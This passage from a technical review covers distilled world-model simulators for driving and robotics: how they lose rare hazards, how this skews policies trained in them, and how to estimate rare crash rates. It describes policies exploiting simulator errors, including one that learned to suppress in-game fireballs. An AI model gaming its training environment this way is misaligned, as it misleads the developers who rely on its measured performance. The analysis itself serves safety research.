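Repeating the failures already in the official data barely helped, leaving 78% scored as successes. In another comparison, with 140 failures in each set, new failures by robot policies left 67% scored as successes, while altered demonstrations left 47%. An altered demonstration starts the same way as a successful one, so the model sees different actions lead to different outcomes from the same situation. Xu and colleagues caution that the two sets also differed in the type and timing of failures. Still,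 their result is a reason to doubt that giving extra weight to a few recorded accidents would be enough.

Low optimism can also be misleading. On one set of longer tasks, the model scored only 2.5% of failures as successes, but 99% of successes as failures.

Generated videos also improved. For 15 failing actions on a real robot arm, human raters saw success in eight of the original model's videos and in none of the retrained model's. The test was small and covered only one task, and the researchers did not establish that retraining made the robot perform better.

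### Training beyond successful demonstrations

Running altered actions on real robots is slow, so *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored the generated videos instead. People labelled visible defects, such as an object rising after the gripper missed it, in videos from several world models. *DreamTrue* trained a reward model on these labels, then used reinforcement learning to make the world model produce fewer defects.

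On 160 altered actions, the number of videos with an interaction defect fell from 77 (48.12%) to 10 (6.25%). The model's combined video-quality score on recorded actions dropped slightly, from 72.84 to 72.51, so it did not reflect the improvement.

This method corrects visibly impossible outcomes but doesn't teach the model how often possible ones should occur. If a cup should slip from the gripper once in 20 attempts, a model that always shows a secure grip still produces 20 plausible videos, with no defects for the reward model to penalize.

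*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) added 88,000 clips from the CARLA driving simulator to about 4 million real ones. Human drivers rarely crash or leave the road, so models trained only on their footage tend to show a safe outcome whatever the steering command. Some of the CARLA clips therefore came from a program that chose steering and speed at random.

The added clips made up only about 2% of the total but helped even with ordinary driving. The mismatch between the commanded path and the generated one fell from 1.18 to 0.86, compared with 0.58 for real footage. Human raters also preferred the full model for unsafe actions. The researchers did not measure how often its collisions matched real ones. Random steering also mainly supplies hazards that the car itself causes, leaving out, for example, a pedestrian who misjudges a gap.

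Yang, Chitta and colleagues also note that ReSim is slow because it uses many denoising steps. Distilling it for real-time use could remove some of the unsafe outcomes they added.

### How diffusion models learn rare examples

Even when the training data contains a hazard at the right frequency, the teacher may generate it less often. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) studied this with artificial strings built from nested rules, some much more common than others. Because the researchers knew the exact probability of every rule, they could measure how often each model used it.

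Early in training, the frequency with which the models produced each rule moved towards the correct one. Later, as the models began to copy parts of the training data, they overproduced the most common rules and underproduced the rarer ones. The models also reproduced unusual training examples later than typical ones, even though each example appeared only once.

A similar phase occurred with photographs of faces. After image quality became good, but before the model copied many training images, it generated common combinations of features more often. In a larger model, FID did not reveal the shift. Stopping when the error on held-out data starts to rise usually avoids this phase, but the phase can start close to that point, so developers who save the model infrequently may miss it. A world model trained on millions of varied clips may never reach the phase. The risk seems greater when developers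 train for a long time on a small, specialised dataset.

López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, show that a model can also store a rare example without generating it. They added images to a training set of 10,000, with between one and 32 copies of each, and drew 100,000 samples from the trained model. An added image appeared in the samples only if the training set contained about eight or more copies of it.

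To look for images that the model had memorised but did not generate, the researchers started from a training image and repeatedly ran the denoiser on its own output at a fixed noise level. If the model has memorised the image, the output stays close to it even at high noise levels. The most unusual of the added images were coloured digits. Of the coloured digits that the model never generated, the test flagged 88% as memorised.

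Their theory explains the difference. Suppose an image has a small probability $\theta$ and its only neighbour is a distance $d$ away. An ideal denoiser keeps returning the image up to a noise level of about

$$\sigma_c \approx \frac{d}{\sqrt{2\ln(1/\theta)}}$$

Reducing $\theta$ from one in 100 to one in 10,000 lowers this level by only 29%, but it makes the image 100 times less likely to appear in a sample. A teacher can therefore easily reconstruct an unusual accident from a partly noisy clip but almost never generate it from pure noise. A developer who tests only reconstruction would overestimate how often the teacher generates the accident.

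An image with four copies made up about one in 2,900 training images. If the model had reproduced its training images in proportion, this image would have appeared about 35 times, but it never appeared. The test counted only close copies, so it would not have counted new coloured digits even if the model had learned to generate them. The result therefore doesn't show that whole categories disappear below eight examples.

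### How losses multiply

The teacher's error, $p(A)/r(A)$, itself has two parts. Let $d(A)$ be the frequency of a hazard in the training data, after filtering and weighting. The earlier formula for the student's frequency relative to the real world then becomes

$$\frac{q(A)}{r(A)} = \frac{d(A)}{r(A)} \times \frac{p(A)}{d(A)} \times \frac{q(A)}{p(A)}$$

The factors cover the choice of data, the training of the teacher and distillation. No study has measured all three for one hazard. As an illustration, suppose they are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3:

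| | Ratio to the row above | Frequency of the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Real world | | 1 in 10,000 |
| Training data | 0.5 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Teacher | 0.6 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Student | 0.3 | 1 in 111,000 |

The student produces the hazard at 0.09 times its real frequency. Comparing the student only with its teacher would give a retention ratio of 0.3, which leaves out the loss before distillation. Counting each of the student's hazards 3.3 times would restore the teacher's frequency of one in 33,000, which is still less than a third of the real frequency. Perfect distillation would also give one in 33,000, because it copies the teacher's frequency.

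The formula is exact, but the factors can affect one another. If the teacher generates a hazard only after training on some minimum number of examples, a filter that removes half of them could reduce the hazard's frequency in the teacher's output to almost zero. The loss would then appear in the second factor, although the filter caused it. Distillation may also reduce a hazard's frequency by a larger proportion when the hazard is rarer in the teacher, as it would if the student moved the noise boundary by a fixed distance. Restoring examples to the data could therefore improve all three factors.

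Developers also have to measure each factor on the mix of hazards that reaches that stage. Suppose half of all real collisions involve pedestrians and half involve other cars. The teacher loses every pedestrian collision, and the student then loses every collision between cars. If developers test the student by requesting equal numbers of both kinds, it might render all the pedestrian cases and none of the others, for an apparent ratio of 0.5. Multiplying this by the teacher's 0.5 suggests that a quarter of collisions remain, but the student produces none in unprompted rollouts.

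## How a missing hazard changes the policy trained on it

A shortage of hazards in a simulator does harm when it changes what a policy does. A policy can learn by trial and error. It acts in many rollouts, a reward function scores them, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The total reward in a rollout is its return, $R$. Training in a student searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return under the student's distribution $q$:

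$$J_q(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q,\pi}[R]$$

The developer wants the policy with the highest expected return in the real world. A hazard lowers expected return by its probability times the return lost when it happens, so making a crash one-tenth as likely has the same effect as making it one-tenth as severe.

### Choosing a speed

Suppose a policy can drive slowly or fast. Driving fast saves 1 unit per trip but carries a 0.0001 chance of a crash that loses 50,000 units. The expected loss from crashes is 5 units per trip, so driving slowly is better by 4 units per trip.

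Now suppose the teacher is accurate and the student has a retention ratio of $\rho$ for the crash. In the student, driving fast changes the expected return by $1-5\rho$. This is positive when $\rho$ is below 0.2, so a policy trained in the student learns to drive fast when it should drive slowly. The threshold is higher when the true expected returns of the two speeds are closer. If driving fast saved 4 units instead of 1, any ratio below 0.8 would reverse the decision.

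Real policies can also choose speeds in between. Let $x$ run from 0 for slow to 1 for fast, and suppose the saving is $x$ and the expected crash loss is $5x^2$. The student's best speed is then $x = 1/(10\rho)$, which is 0.1 when the ratio $\rho$ is 1. At a ratio of 0.5 it is 0.2, and the real expected crash loss cancels the whole saving. At 0.1 the policy drives at full speed. This version has no safe range, because any ratio below 1 makes the policy somewhat faster.

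Reducing the penalty for crashes in training offers a parallel to making them less likely. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) compares three driving policies trained with different penalty weights for collisions and leaving the road. With weights of 3.0, 0.5 and 0.1, the policies collided in 0.0%, 0.5% and 4.4% of simulated runs, respectively. Cutting the weights fivefold, from 0.5 to 0.1, made collisions about nine times as common. Making crashes less likely could do more damage than reducing the penalty, because the policy would also have fewer crashes to learn from.

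Testing the fast policy in the same student would not reveal the mistake. At a ratio of 0.1, a test of 10,000 fast trips would contain no crash about 90% of the time and would then show a saving of 10,000 units. On the road, the same number of trips would cause one crash on average and cost 50,000 units. Wang and colleagues note more generally in their safety survey that a planner can report no violations and still be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event. They add that a simulator's value for evaluation depends on whether it is sufficiently independent of the system being evaluated.

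Testing a policy in new scenes does not make the test independent of the world model used for training. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports improved safety for a driving policy fine-tuned in generated scenarios and then tested in scenarios built from held-out scenes. Such a test can show whether the policy has memorised its training scenes, but the same world model appears to have generated both sets of scenarios, so a hazard it never produces would be missing from the test too.

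### Averaging over the worst trips

A developer who worries about rare disasters might train for the worst outcomes instead of the average. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. If a crash has probability $h$, no greater than $\alpha$, and costs $C$, far more than anything else that can happen, it contributes

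$$\frac{hC}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.1%, a tenth of the worst fast trips are crashes at the true rate, and they contribute 5,000 units. The contribution shrinks in step with the retention ratio:

| Retention ratio | Gain per fast trip in the student | Real gain per fast trip | Crash contribution to the worst 0.1% in the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 5,000 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −4 | 1,000 |
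| 0.1 | +0.5 | −4 | 500 |
| 0 | +1 | −4 | 0 |

CVaR helps if the student still produces some crashes. At a ratio of 0.1, a contribution of 500 still far outweighs a saving of 1, so a risk-averse policy would drive slowly where an ordinary one would not. But if the student never produces the crash, its worst trips contain no crash to avoid, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

The protection also depends on a crash occurring during training. At a ratio of 0.1, a run of 10,000 fast trips usually contains none, so the estimated contribution is zero rather than 500. If the run contains a single crash, its worst ten trips average a loss of about 5,000, which makes the estimate ten times too high.

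Risk aversion could even make a policy more vulnerable to the missing hazard. Suppose the student generates rear-end collisions after hard braking, but never a pedestrian stepping into the road. A policy trained on the student's worst outcomes would learn to avoid hard braking, which it needs when a pedestrian appears.

### Model exploitation

So far the policy has faced a fixed choice, but training searches through many choices. Model exploitation is the tendency of a planner or policy to seek out states and actions for which the model wrongly predicts a high return. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) names it as the failure mode of training policies in world models.

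A policy can exploit a model's errors without any intent to cheat, because choosing the plan with the highest estimated return tends to select one that the model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good in reality, and the model's estimates of their returns have independent normal errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected overestimate for the plan with the highest estimate is about 3.2. With only ten plans, it would be about 1.5.

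This makes an average retention ratio a poor guide to safety. If a student doubles the crash risk at one junction and removes it at another, the ratio still averages 1, but a policy trained in that student learns to drive slowly through the first and fast through the second. With the numbers from the speed example, it loses 4 units each time it crosses the second junction in reality. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek et al., 2026), a paper on robot world models, similarly warns that a planner will exploit errors wherever training data coverage is weak.

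An early experiment shows how badly this can go when a hazard disappears altogether. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained a policy inside a learned version of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They varied the model's temperature, a sampling setting that controls how random its predictions are, and tested each policy in the real game:

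| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the policy did. The policy scored nearly perfectly there but did no better in the real game than random play, which scored 210. Scores varied a lot between games, but the reversal at low temperature is far too large to be chance. Fireballs are common in the real game, so the experiment shows what happens when a model drops an outcome, but not how distillation treats a rare one.

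Some policies also learned to suppress the hazard by moving in ways that kept the monsters from firing during some rollouts and extinguished fireballs that were already forming. These movements were easier to find because the policy could read the model's internal state. A policy that sees only generated camera frames has less information to exploit, but it can still learn which manoeuvres make pedestrians vanish.

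One design choice in that experiment resembles dropping a hazard on a small scale. The model predicted the probability of death at each time step, and the learned game ended only when that probability exceeded 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber found this cutoff more stable than sampling, because death is unlikely at any single step. But with this cutoff, a position with a 10% chance of death at the next step was completely safe in the learned game.

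### A rule that random checks miss

Comparing the simulator with reality before training begins can miss such omissions. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (July 2026), Aguilar Martín calculated how often this happens. In the study, a language model wrote the rules of a game as a program, and a planner used the program to choose moves. The program passed inspection if it correctly predicted every move in a sample of random games. As with hazards in a training set, if a rule comes into play in a random game with probability $r$, the probability that it never comes into play in $N$ independent games is $(1-r)^N$.

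The test case was a small chess-like game with an added rule that the side with more pieces wins if neither side has won after 100 moves. The rule decided 2.5% of random games, so a check of 40 random games would miss it 36% of the time. Capable players reach the move limit much more often, in 43% of games between two planners compared with 3% of random games.

A planner without the rule predicts that those games will end in a draw, so it assigns no value to finishing with more pieces. Its win rate was 0.404, compared with 0.495 for a planner with the full rules (2,400 games each, counting draws as half a win). The faulty rules still gave correct answers for more than 98% of the positions the planner visited. This comparison used a hand-written program that omitted the rule. When the language model wrote the program from incomplete rules, 9 of 20 attempts passed the check, and the resulting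 planners had an even lower win rate of 0.345.

A check of 1,000 rollouts misses a one-in-10,000 hazard 90% of the time, and a check of 10,000 misses it 37% of the time. The formula also assumes that the checks would recognise the hazard if it occurred. In addition, $r$ reflects the situations the developer samples, but the trained policy may spend far more time where the hazard arises. In another of Aguilar Martín's games, 2,000 random playthroughs revealed no errors in a faulty program, but replacing one of them with a playthrough by a trusted planner exposed the fault.

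An omission is easier to find than to repair. Adding 54 moves that showed the missing rule in action did not get the language model to write the rule, but stating it in the instructions did. Neural world models learn from examples differently, so this part of the result may not apply to them.

### Policies trained in learned simulators

On ordinary tasks, policies trained in world models can do about as well as policies trained on real data. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared robot policies trained entirely on simulated demonstrations with policies trained entirely on real ones. One type of policy scored 87.9% with simulated data and 90.3% with real data, and another scored 76.2% and 73.6%. In *WoVR+* (2026), success rates in the world model and on the real robot correlated at 0.97 across six combinations of task and policy. Each rate came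 from only 120 rollouts, so this correlation, like the near-perfect ones for RoboWorld, is little evidence about one-in-10,000 failures.

The errors researchers find tend to make policies look better than they are. When Li and colleagues tested *DreamTrue*, the line they fitted to the baseline world models' results implied that a policy that really succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 91% of the time, and one that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 18% of the time. The overstatement was largest for the worst policies, whose failures a developer most needs to see. *DreamTrue* cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1.

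Such errors can also affect training. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes a method that accounts for hallucinated rollouts when training a robot policy. Average success rose from 48.7% before this training to 63.7% after it, compared with 60.9% for the best competing method. But a better world model does not guarantee a better policy. In Xu and colleagues' tests, correcting the world model's optimism left mean task success about the same, at 96.55% against 96.80%.

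*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a simulator's omissions relate to a policy's habits. Kieto trained a policy only inside a small learned simulator of a battle game between two teams of five heroes, then tested it in the real game. Heroes died only 42% as often in the simulator as in the real game, and the policy took too many risks, losing 3.3 heroes for every enemy it killed. The simulator also produced only 17% as many stuns as the real game, and the policy seldom used a stun to set up a kill.

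Kieto treats this link as an inference, because no experiment changed the simulated death rate alone. The final policy also trained without a penalty for dying, which could explain some of its recklessness. An earlier policy trained with the penalty lost even more heroes per kill, about 4.2, so the missing penalty is probably not the whole explanation.

During training, the policy's real performance repeatedly collapsed, from about 30 wins in 60 games to between zero and eight within four to six updates. Nothing that Kieto measured inside the simulator tracked the fall. Simulated reward correlated with real wins at only 0.23, while the number of real kills correlated at 0.84. The policy had become too cautious because the simulator rewarded safe play too much, so it learned to stop fighting. A simulator can evidently make a policy reckless in some respects and timid in others.

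### Training on oversampled hazards

Developers can avoid much of this problem by deliberately adding hazards to training rollouts. For example, they can put a pedestrian in a tenth of all rollouts, so that how often the policy encounters one no longer depends on how often the student would generate one on its own.

A policy can also act safely without being trained on a hazard's true frequency. In the speed example, going slowly is the right choice whenever the crash probability is above one in 50,000. A policy trained with crashes in one out of ten fast trips would therefore make the same choice as one trained at the true rate of one in 10,000. When caution has only a small downside and the accident would be terrible, the best action stays the same over a very wide range of frequencies.

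Levy and colleagues apply similar reasoning to robots. They inject bad actions into simulated training runs so their world model learns about mistakes, recoveries and failed attempts. They argue that a planner doesn't need exact predictions of return, only a correct ranking of better and worse states. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) also argues for showing policies realistic failures, because these teach a policy what to avoid and stop it from fitting overly optimistic dynamics.

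The reply is convincing for hazards that someone thought to prescribe. A developer who adds pedestrians but not falling cargo gets a policy trained only for pedestrians. If the student has also stopped producing falling cargo, nothing in training discourages the policy from following a loaded truck too closely. Even ranking fast and slow driving correctly requires the crash to be frequent enough in the simulator.

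Prescribing the start of a hazard also doesn't ensure that its consequences are right. The probability of hitting a pedestrian is

$$\Pr(\text{hit}) = \Pr(\text{steps out}) \times \Pr(\text{hit}\mid\text{steps out, action})$$

and the developer sets only the first factor. Suppose a fast car really hits the pedestrian half the time, but the student shows a hit only 5% of the time, perhaps because its pedestrians tend to jump back. The policy then sees a tenth as many hits as it should, however many pedestrians the developer adds. Oversampling could offset this shortfall if the developer knew about it, but not if the student never shows a hit. This matters less when an outside physics engine tracks the car and the pedestrian and decides whether they collide.

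The third difficulty is needless caution. If driving fast on a quiet road causes a crash once in a million trips, the expected loss is 0.05 units, so the policy should drive fast and save 0.95. If training raises the crash rate to one in 100, the expected loss appears to be 500, and the policy learns to drive slowly. Reweighting the crashes, as in oversampled distillation, would restore the right choice, but a student that no longer models the hazard cannot provide the real crash frequency needed to set the weights.

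How much speed a policy loses by training on hazards depends on how developers choose them. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compares two ways of training driving policies on deliberately dangerous traffic. In dangerous test scenarios, one policy had an average speed of 6.85 and a collision rate of 37%. The other, which had trained on a wide range of danger levels, averaged 8.98 and collided 31% of the time. The faster policy also collided less, so a better mix of hazards avoided some of the apparent trade-off between speed and safety. The comparison doesn't show how much speed either method gave up, because it doesn't include a policy trained on hazards at their natural frequencies.

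Oversampling therefore makes the retention ratio much less important for known hazards whose consequences the simulator simulates correctly. Developers still need the natural frequencies of these hazards to decide how much caution is worthwhile and to estimate how often the finished policy will crash.

### Policies from slow and fast simulators

No published experiment appears to have trained one policy in a teacher and another in its distilled student, then compared their real-world failure rates. The nearest result is *DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which took a driving world model that needed 100 steps per frame and trained it to work in as few as one. With 16, 4 and 1 steps, the resulting policies scored 87.7, 87.8 and 87.7 on a standard benchmark. The score was 86.4 when the original model was run in one step without the extra training.

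This is encouraging for average driving, but it doesn't quite compare teacher and student, because all three settings used the same retrained network and none was the original 100-step model. The test set had 136 scenes, too few to show a difference in rare crashes. The method also considers only paths that end near the one a human driver took, which limits how far the policy can exploit the world model. A separate simulator supplied the labels that taught the reward model to recognise collisions, so the policy depended less on the world model to generate collisions.

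*Horizon Imagination* (Cohen, Nabati and colleagues, 2026) found that policies for video games performed as well when the world model used half as many denoising steps. The method saves steps by generating several future frames in parallel and involves no distillation. The study did not measure rare failures.

An older comparison suggests where cutting denoising steps could do harm. In a boxing game described in *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024), one step blurred the opponent's possible movements together, while several steps produced one of them. The policy's own boxer stayed sharp in both cases because the model was given the policy's action. In a driving simulator, the corresponding risk would be blurring other road users, whose moves the model has to predict without being given their actions. The boxing model had not been distilled to work in one step, and a student trained to do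 so should blur less.

Kieto's experiment comes closest to the missing design, although neither of its simulators was distilled from the other. Kieto trained copies of one policy in two fixed simulators, one of which had learned from that policy's recent games. The copies trained in that simulator won 58.2% of 600 real games, compared with 49.0% for the others. The same design would work for a teacher and its student, but a crash that happens once in 10,000 trials would occur only 0.06 times on average in 600. Researchers could see a difference much sooner by measuring what the two policies do before any crash, such as how fast each drives past a parked van.

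## Estimating the probability of rare outcomes

A few hundred real trials are too few to measure a one-in-10,000 crash rate, but a fast distilled model can generate millions of rollouts. Developers can estimate the rate by counting crashes in those rollouts, or use methods that need far fewer rollouts for the same accuracy.

### Counting hazards

The simplest estimate comes from running the student $n$ times and dividing the number of hazards by $n$. Finkel and O'Gorman (2025), in *Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times*, a paper on simulating extreme weather, give the relative error of such a count. This is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the probability itself:

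$$\frac{\sqrt{q(A)\,(1-q(A))/n}}{q(A)} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,q(A)}}$$

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of hazards observed, which is $n\,q(A)$ on average over $n$ rollouts. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 hazards. If the hazard occurs once in a million rollouts, observing that many takes about 100 million rollouts.

A count of zero still puts an upper bound on $q(A)$. The chance of seeing no hazard in $n$ rollouts, $(1-q(A))^n$, falls to 5% when $q(A)$ is about $3/n$. Three million rollouts without a hazard therefore give a 95% upper bound of about one in a million, but they don't show that the hazard is impossible in the student.

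A 20-second rollout at 30 frames per second has 600 frames. At the 68 frames per second that *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports for one camera on one GPU, 100 million rollouts would take about 28 GPU-years, or ten days on 1,000 GPUs. If the same model used 50 denoising steps instead of two, they would take roughly 500 GPU-years. Distillation therefore makes it practical for a large company to estimate a hazard rate by counting rare outcomes in rollouts, but the estimate is of the rate in the distilled model, which may differ from the real-world rate.

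These figures also hold only if the rollouts are independent and start from representative states. Ten million rollouts from 100 junctions would give a precise hazard rate for those junctions, but 100 junctions may be too few to represent a city.

### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) name the underlying difficulty. Most driving data contains very little information about dangerous events, because they are rare and can arise from a vast number of combinations of weather, road layout and behaviour. Liu and Feng argue that the usual phrase "long tail" misdescribes the problem, because rarity causes it whatever the shape of the distribution.

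They estimate that evaluating a vehicle's safety takes hundreds of millions of miles of test driving. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 100 million miles is 600 million 20-second rollouts, which would take about 170 GPU-years at OmniDreams' speed. Crash rates get harder to measure as policies improve, since a policy that crashes a tenth as often needs ten times as many rollouts.

Rarity also makes training noisy. Liu and Feng consider the case where only a small share $P(B)$ of the training data is safety-critical and the gradients from the rest average to zero. They prove that dropping the rest leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If gradients are also typically the same size in both kinds of data, dropping the rest reduces the variance by a factor of at least $1/P(B)$, which is a million for one-in-a-million events.

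The first condition is hard to meet. Liu and Feng have in mind tasks such as training simulated cars to behave dangerously, where a policy learns almost nothing from uneventful driving. A policy that also has to learn ordinary driving would lose useful training data if its developers discarded the uneventful rollouts. The theorem is also about training gradients, so it doesn't by itself give a faster way to estimate a crash rate.

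### Importance sampling

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates how often a continuous measure of safety falls below a threshold in ordinary traffic. It argues that proving a vehicle always behaves correctly is infeasible, partly because "correct" is hard to define. For example, a car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck.

Importance sampling answers such questions by drawing rollouts from a different distribution $g$, the proposal, which produces hazards more often. It then weights each rollout to undo the change:

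$$\hat q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[x_i\in A]\,\frac{q(x_i)}{g(x_i)}, \qquad x_i\sim g$$

The weights do the same job as the ones that correct for oversampled hazards in distillation. The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat q)=\frac1n\left[\int_A \frac{q(x)^2}{g(x)}\,dx-q(A)^2\right]$$

The integral is large if the proposal rarely produces some hazards that are relatively common under $q$. If the proposal never produces them, the estimate converges to a value that is too low. The ideal proposal would draw only hazards, in proportion to their probability under $q$, and the resulting estimate would have no variance, but constructing this proposal requires already knowing $q(A)$.

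Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a hazard occurs when a standard normal variable exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of about one in a million. If we instead draw from a normal distribution with the same variance centred on 4.75, about half the samples are hazards. Each sample $z$ gets the weight $\exp(-4.75z+4.75^2/2)$, which is about 0.000013 at the boundary and smaller beyond it. Estimating the hazard's probability with a relative error of 10% then takes about 540 samples instead of 100 million.

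But suppose the hazard also occurs when the variable is below −4.75, so that its true probability is two in a million. The shifted proposal reaches this second region about once in $10^{21}$ draws, so 540 samples would still give an estimate near one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. The missing half of the probability could not be detected from the samples. In a driving simulator, the two regions might correspond to pedestrians stepping out from the left and from the right.

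One safeguard is to draw a tenth of the samples from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, so the variance is at most about ten times that of plain counting. But a small sample would still miss a hazard that is absent from the other sampling distribution, because only 54 of 540 samples, for example, would come from the original.

### Reweighting the noise

The formula needs $q(x)$, the student's probability density for each generated video, but a few-step student provides no usable value for it because the network turns noise into a video without computing how likely that video was. Calculating the density afterwards would require finding every noise input that produces the same video and measuring how much the network stretches or compresses the space around each input. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) note in *STRESSDREAM*, a paper on steering video world models, that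 density estimates for high-dimensional generative models can be intractable or require too much computation.

The density of the noise, however, is known exactly. If $f_\theta$ is the student, $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $g$ is now a proposal for the noise, then

$$\hat q=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f_\theta(z_i)\in A]\,\frac{\varphi(z_i)}{g(z_i)}, \qquad z_i\sim g$$

estimates the student's hazard probability without any output density. Here $z$ has to include all the random noise in the rollout, both the starting noise for every chunk and any fresh noise added between steps. The same formula works for a many-step teacher.

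A good proposal is hard to find in high dimensions. Vista, a driving world model that Seo and colleagues use, draws 921,600 noise values for a clip of 25 frames. Widening the distribution of every value by 1% would raise the average squared weight from 1, its value when all weights are equal, to more than $10^{77}$, so a few samples would dominate any estimate.

Shifting the noise along a single direction avoids this. The weights then depend only on the position along that direction, so the earlier example applies however many other dimensions there are. But the developer has to find a direction that leads to the hazard. Suppose the right shift has a length of about 5, and the developer estimates it by averaging the noise from 1,000 known hazards. The random error in that average would have a length of about 30, so the estimated direction would be mostly random error.

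Liu and Feng similarly report that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex driving scenes, and that many existing methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects. Importance sampling should work better where an outside traffic simulator controls the other road users. Whether a pedestrian steps out may depend on only a few random numbers, which a developer can reweight much more easily than a million noise values. However, this would estimate the traffic simulator's hazard rate without measuring the video model's own contribution.

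### Splitting a rare event into steps

Splitting breaks a very small probability into larger ones. Let $S$ be the severity of a rollout, such as how close a car comes to a pedestrian, and let the thresholds $u_1<u_2<\dots<u_m$ lead up to the hazard. Then

$$q(A)=q(S>u_1)\times q(S>u_2\mid S>u_1)\times\cdots\times q(S>u_m\mid S>u_{m-1})$$

If each of six thresholds is passed by a tenth of the rollouts that passed the previous one, the estimated probability of passing all six is one in a million. If the rollouts at each stage were independent, 5,400 per stage, or 32,400 in all, would give that estimate a relative error of 10%. Generating them would take about three GPU-days at OmniDreams' speed, and even a version with 50 denoising steps would finish in about 60 GPU-days.

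Rollouts at the later stages descend from the same few ancestors, so they are not independent. If each one carried only a quarter as much information as an independent rollout, the total needed would rise to about 130,000, still far below 100 million.

Subset simulation, which Au and Beck applied to structural reliability in 2001, is one version of this idea. To use it on a world model, a developer could keep the noise vectors whose rollouts passed a threshold and change each one slightly:

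$$z'=\sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,z+\beta\,\xi$$

Here $\xi$ is fresh normal noise and $\beta$ is a small number. If the new rollout still passes the threshold, $z'$ replaces $z$. Otherwise the developer keeps $z$ and counts it again. The formula preserves the standard normal distribution, so repeating the step samples dangerous rollouts in their correct proportions, and the developer doesn't need to choose a proposal distribution.

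If a simulator generates video in order, a developer can also split a rollout partway through. When the rollout becomes dangerous, the developer copies the simulator's memory and continues each copy with different noise. If there are ten copies, each gets a tenth of the original's weight. For weather, Finkel and O'Gorman describe the same general procedure of repeatedly selecting promising runs, perturbing them and dividing their weight among the descendants.

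Both versions need a severity measure that rises before the hazard happens. The average temperature so far works well for a hot summer, and the pressure in the eye works well for a hurricane's peak wind. A pedestrian hidden behind a van may give no visible warning. If severity is zero in every rollout until the pedestrian appears, the intermediate thresholds don't help and the method is no better than counting. A one-step student that switches abruptly between an empty road and a pedestrian could cause the same problem in noise space.

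The thresholds can also discard a hazard. If near misses between cars score higher than a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, the first stage may keep only the rollouts with near misses between cars. The final rollouts would then contain many car collisions but none involving pedestrians, and the estimate would be too low.

### When to split

Finkel and O'Gorman studied what to do when an extreme event gives little warning. They used ensemble boosting, which runs a simulation until it produces an extreme event, then restarts it from some time before the peak with a small change. Restarting too close to the peak produces nearly the same event, while restarting too early produces ordinary weather.

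They tested this in a simplified two-layer model of the atmosphere carrying a tracer, a substance that moves with the wind, and looked for high concentrations of it in a small region. For each of up to 32 extreme events, they tried 20 split times, from 2 to 40 days before the peak, and started 21 changed runs from each. In one example, runs that split two days ahead closely matched the original peak, those that split 16 days ahead produced both higher and lower peaks, and those that split 32 days ahead had mostly lower peaks and little connection to the original event.

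At the latitude examined most closely, the best single split time was 14 days. A typical eddy in this system takes about ten days to turn over, and the best split times across the model were roughly one to three times that long.

In real use, nobody knows the correct answer against which to judge a split time. Finkel and O'Gorman therefore propose choosing the time that maximises an entropy,

$$-\sum_k \Delta Q_k\ln\Delta Q_k$$

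where $\Delta Q_k$ is the share of changed runs that land in severity band $k$, counting only bands above the threshold for an extreme. The sum is largest when the runs stay extreme but spread over many levels of severity. The rule performed reasonably well, although the bands themselves came from a long reference run that a developer would not normally have.

The probability estimates came from averaging the severity distributions of the changed runs over all the original events. Boosting gave more accurate tails at almost every latitude for the same number of original events, but for the same amount of computing it was about as accurate as running the model for longer.

 

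At the main latitude, boosting did somewhat better, matching the longer run's accuracy with a speed-up of 1.5 to 3 times. That comparison left out the computing used to find a good split time. Finkel and O'Gorman were studying the choice of split time rather than trying to maximise speed, and they note that studies of other rare-event methods report speed-ups of 10 to 10,000 times.

The best split time for a driving simulator is unknown, but the same trade-off applies. Copies of a rollout made half a second before an impact will probably end in the same impact, while copies made ten seconds before may never reach the dangerous situation.

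### Searching for a hazard

A developer can also search for noise that produces a hazard. StressDream, the method that Seo and colleagues introduce, starts from random noise, generates a video and asks a vision-language model whether a described event, such as a collision, occurs in it. The score is

$$\ln p(\text{yes})-\ln p(\text{no})$$

and the method repeatedly adjusts the noise to raise it. Sending the gradient back through 50 denoising steps takes too much memory for Vista, so StressDream uses the gradient at the finished video as an approximate direction for changing the noise.

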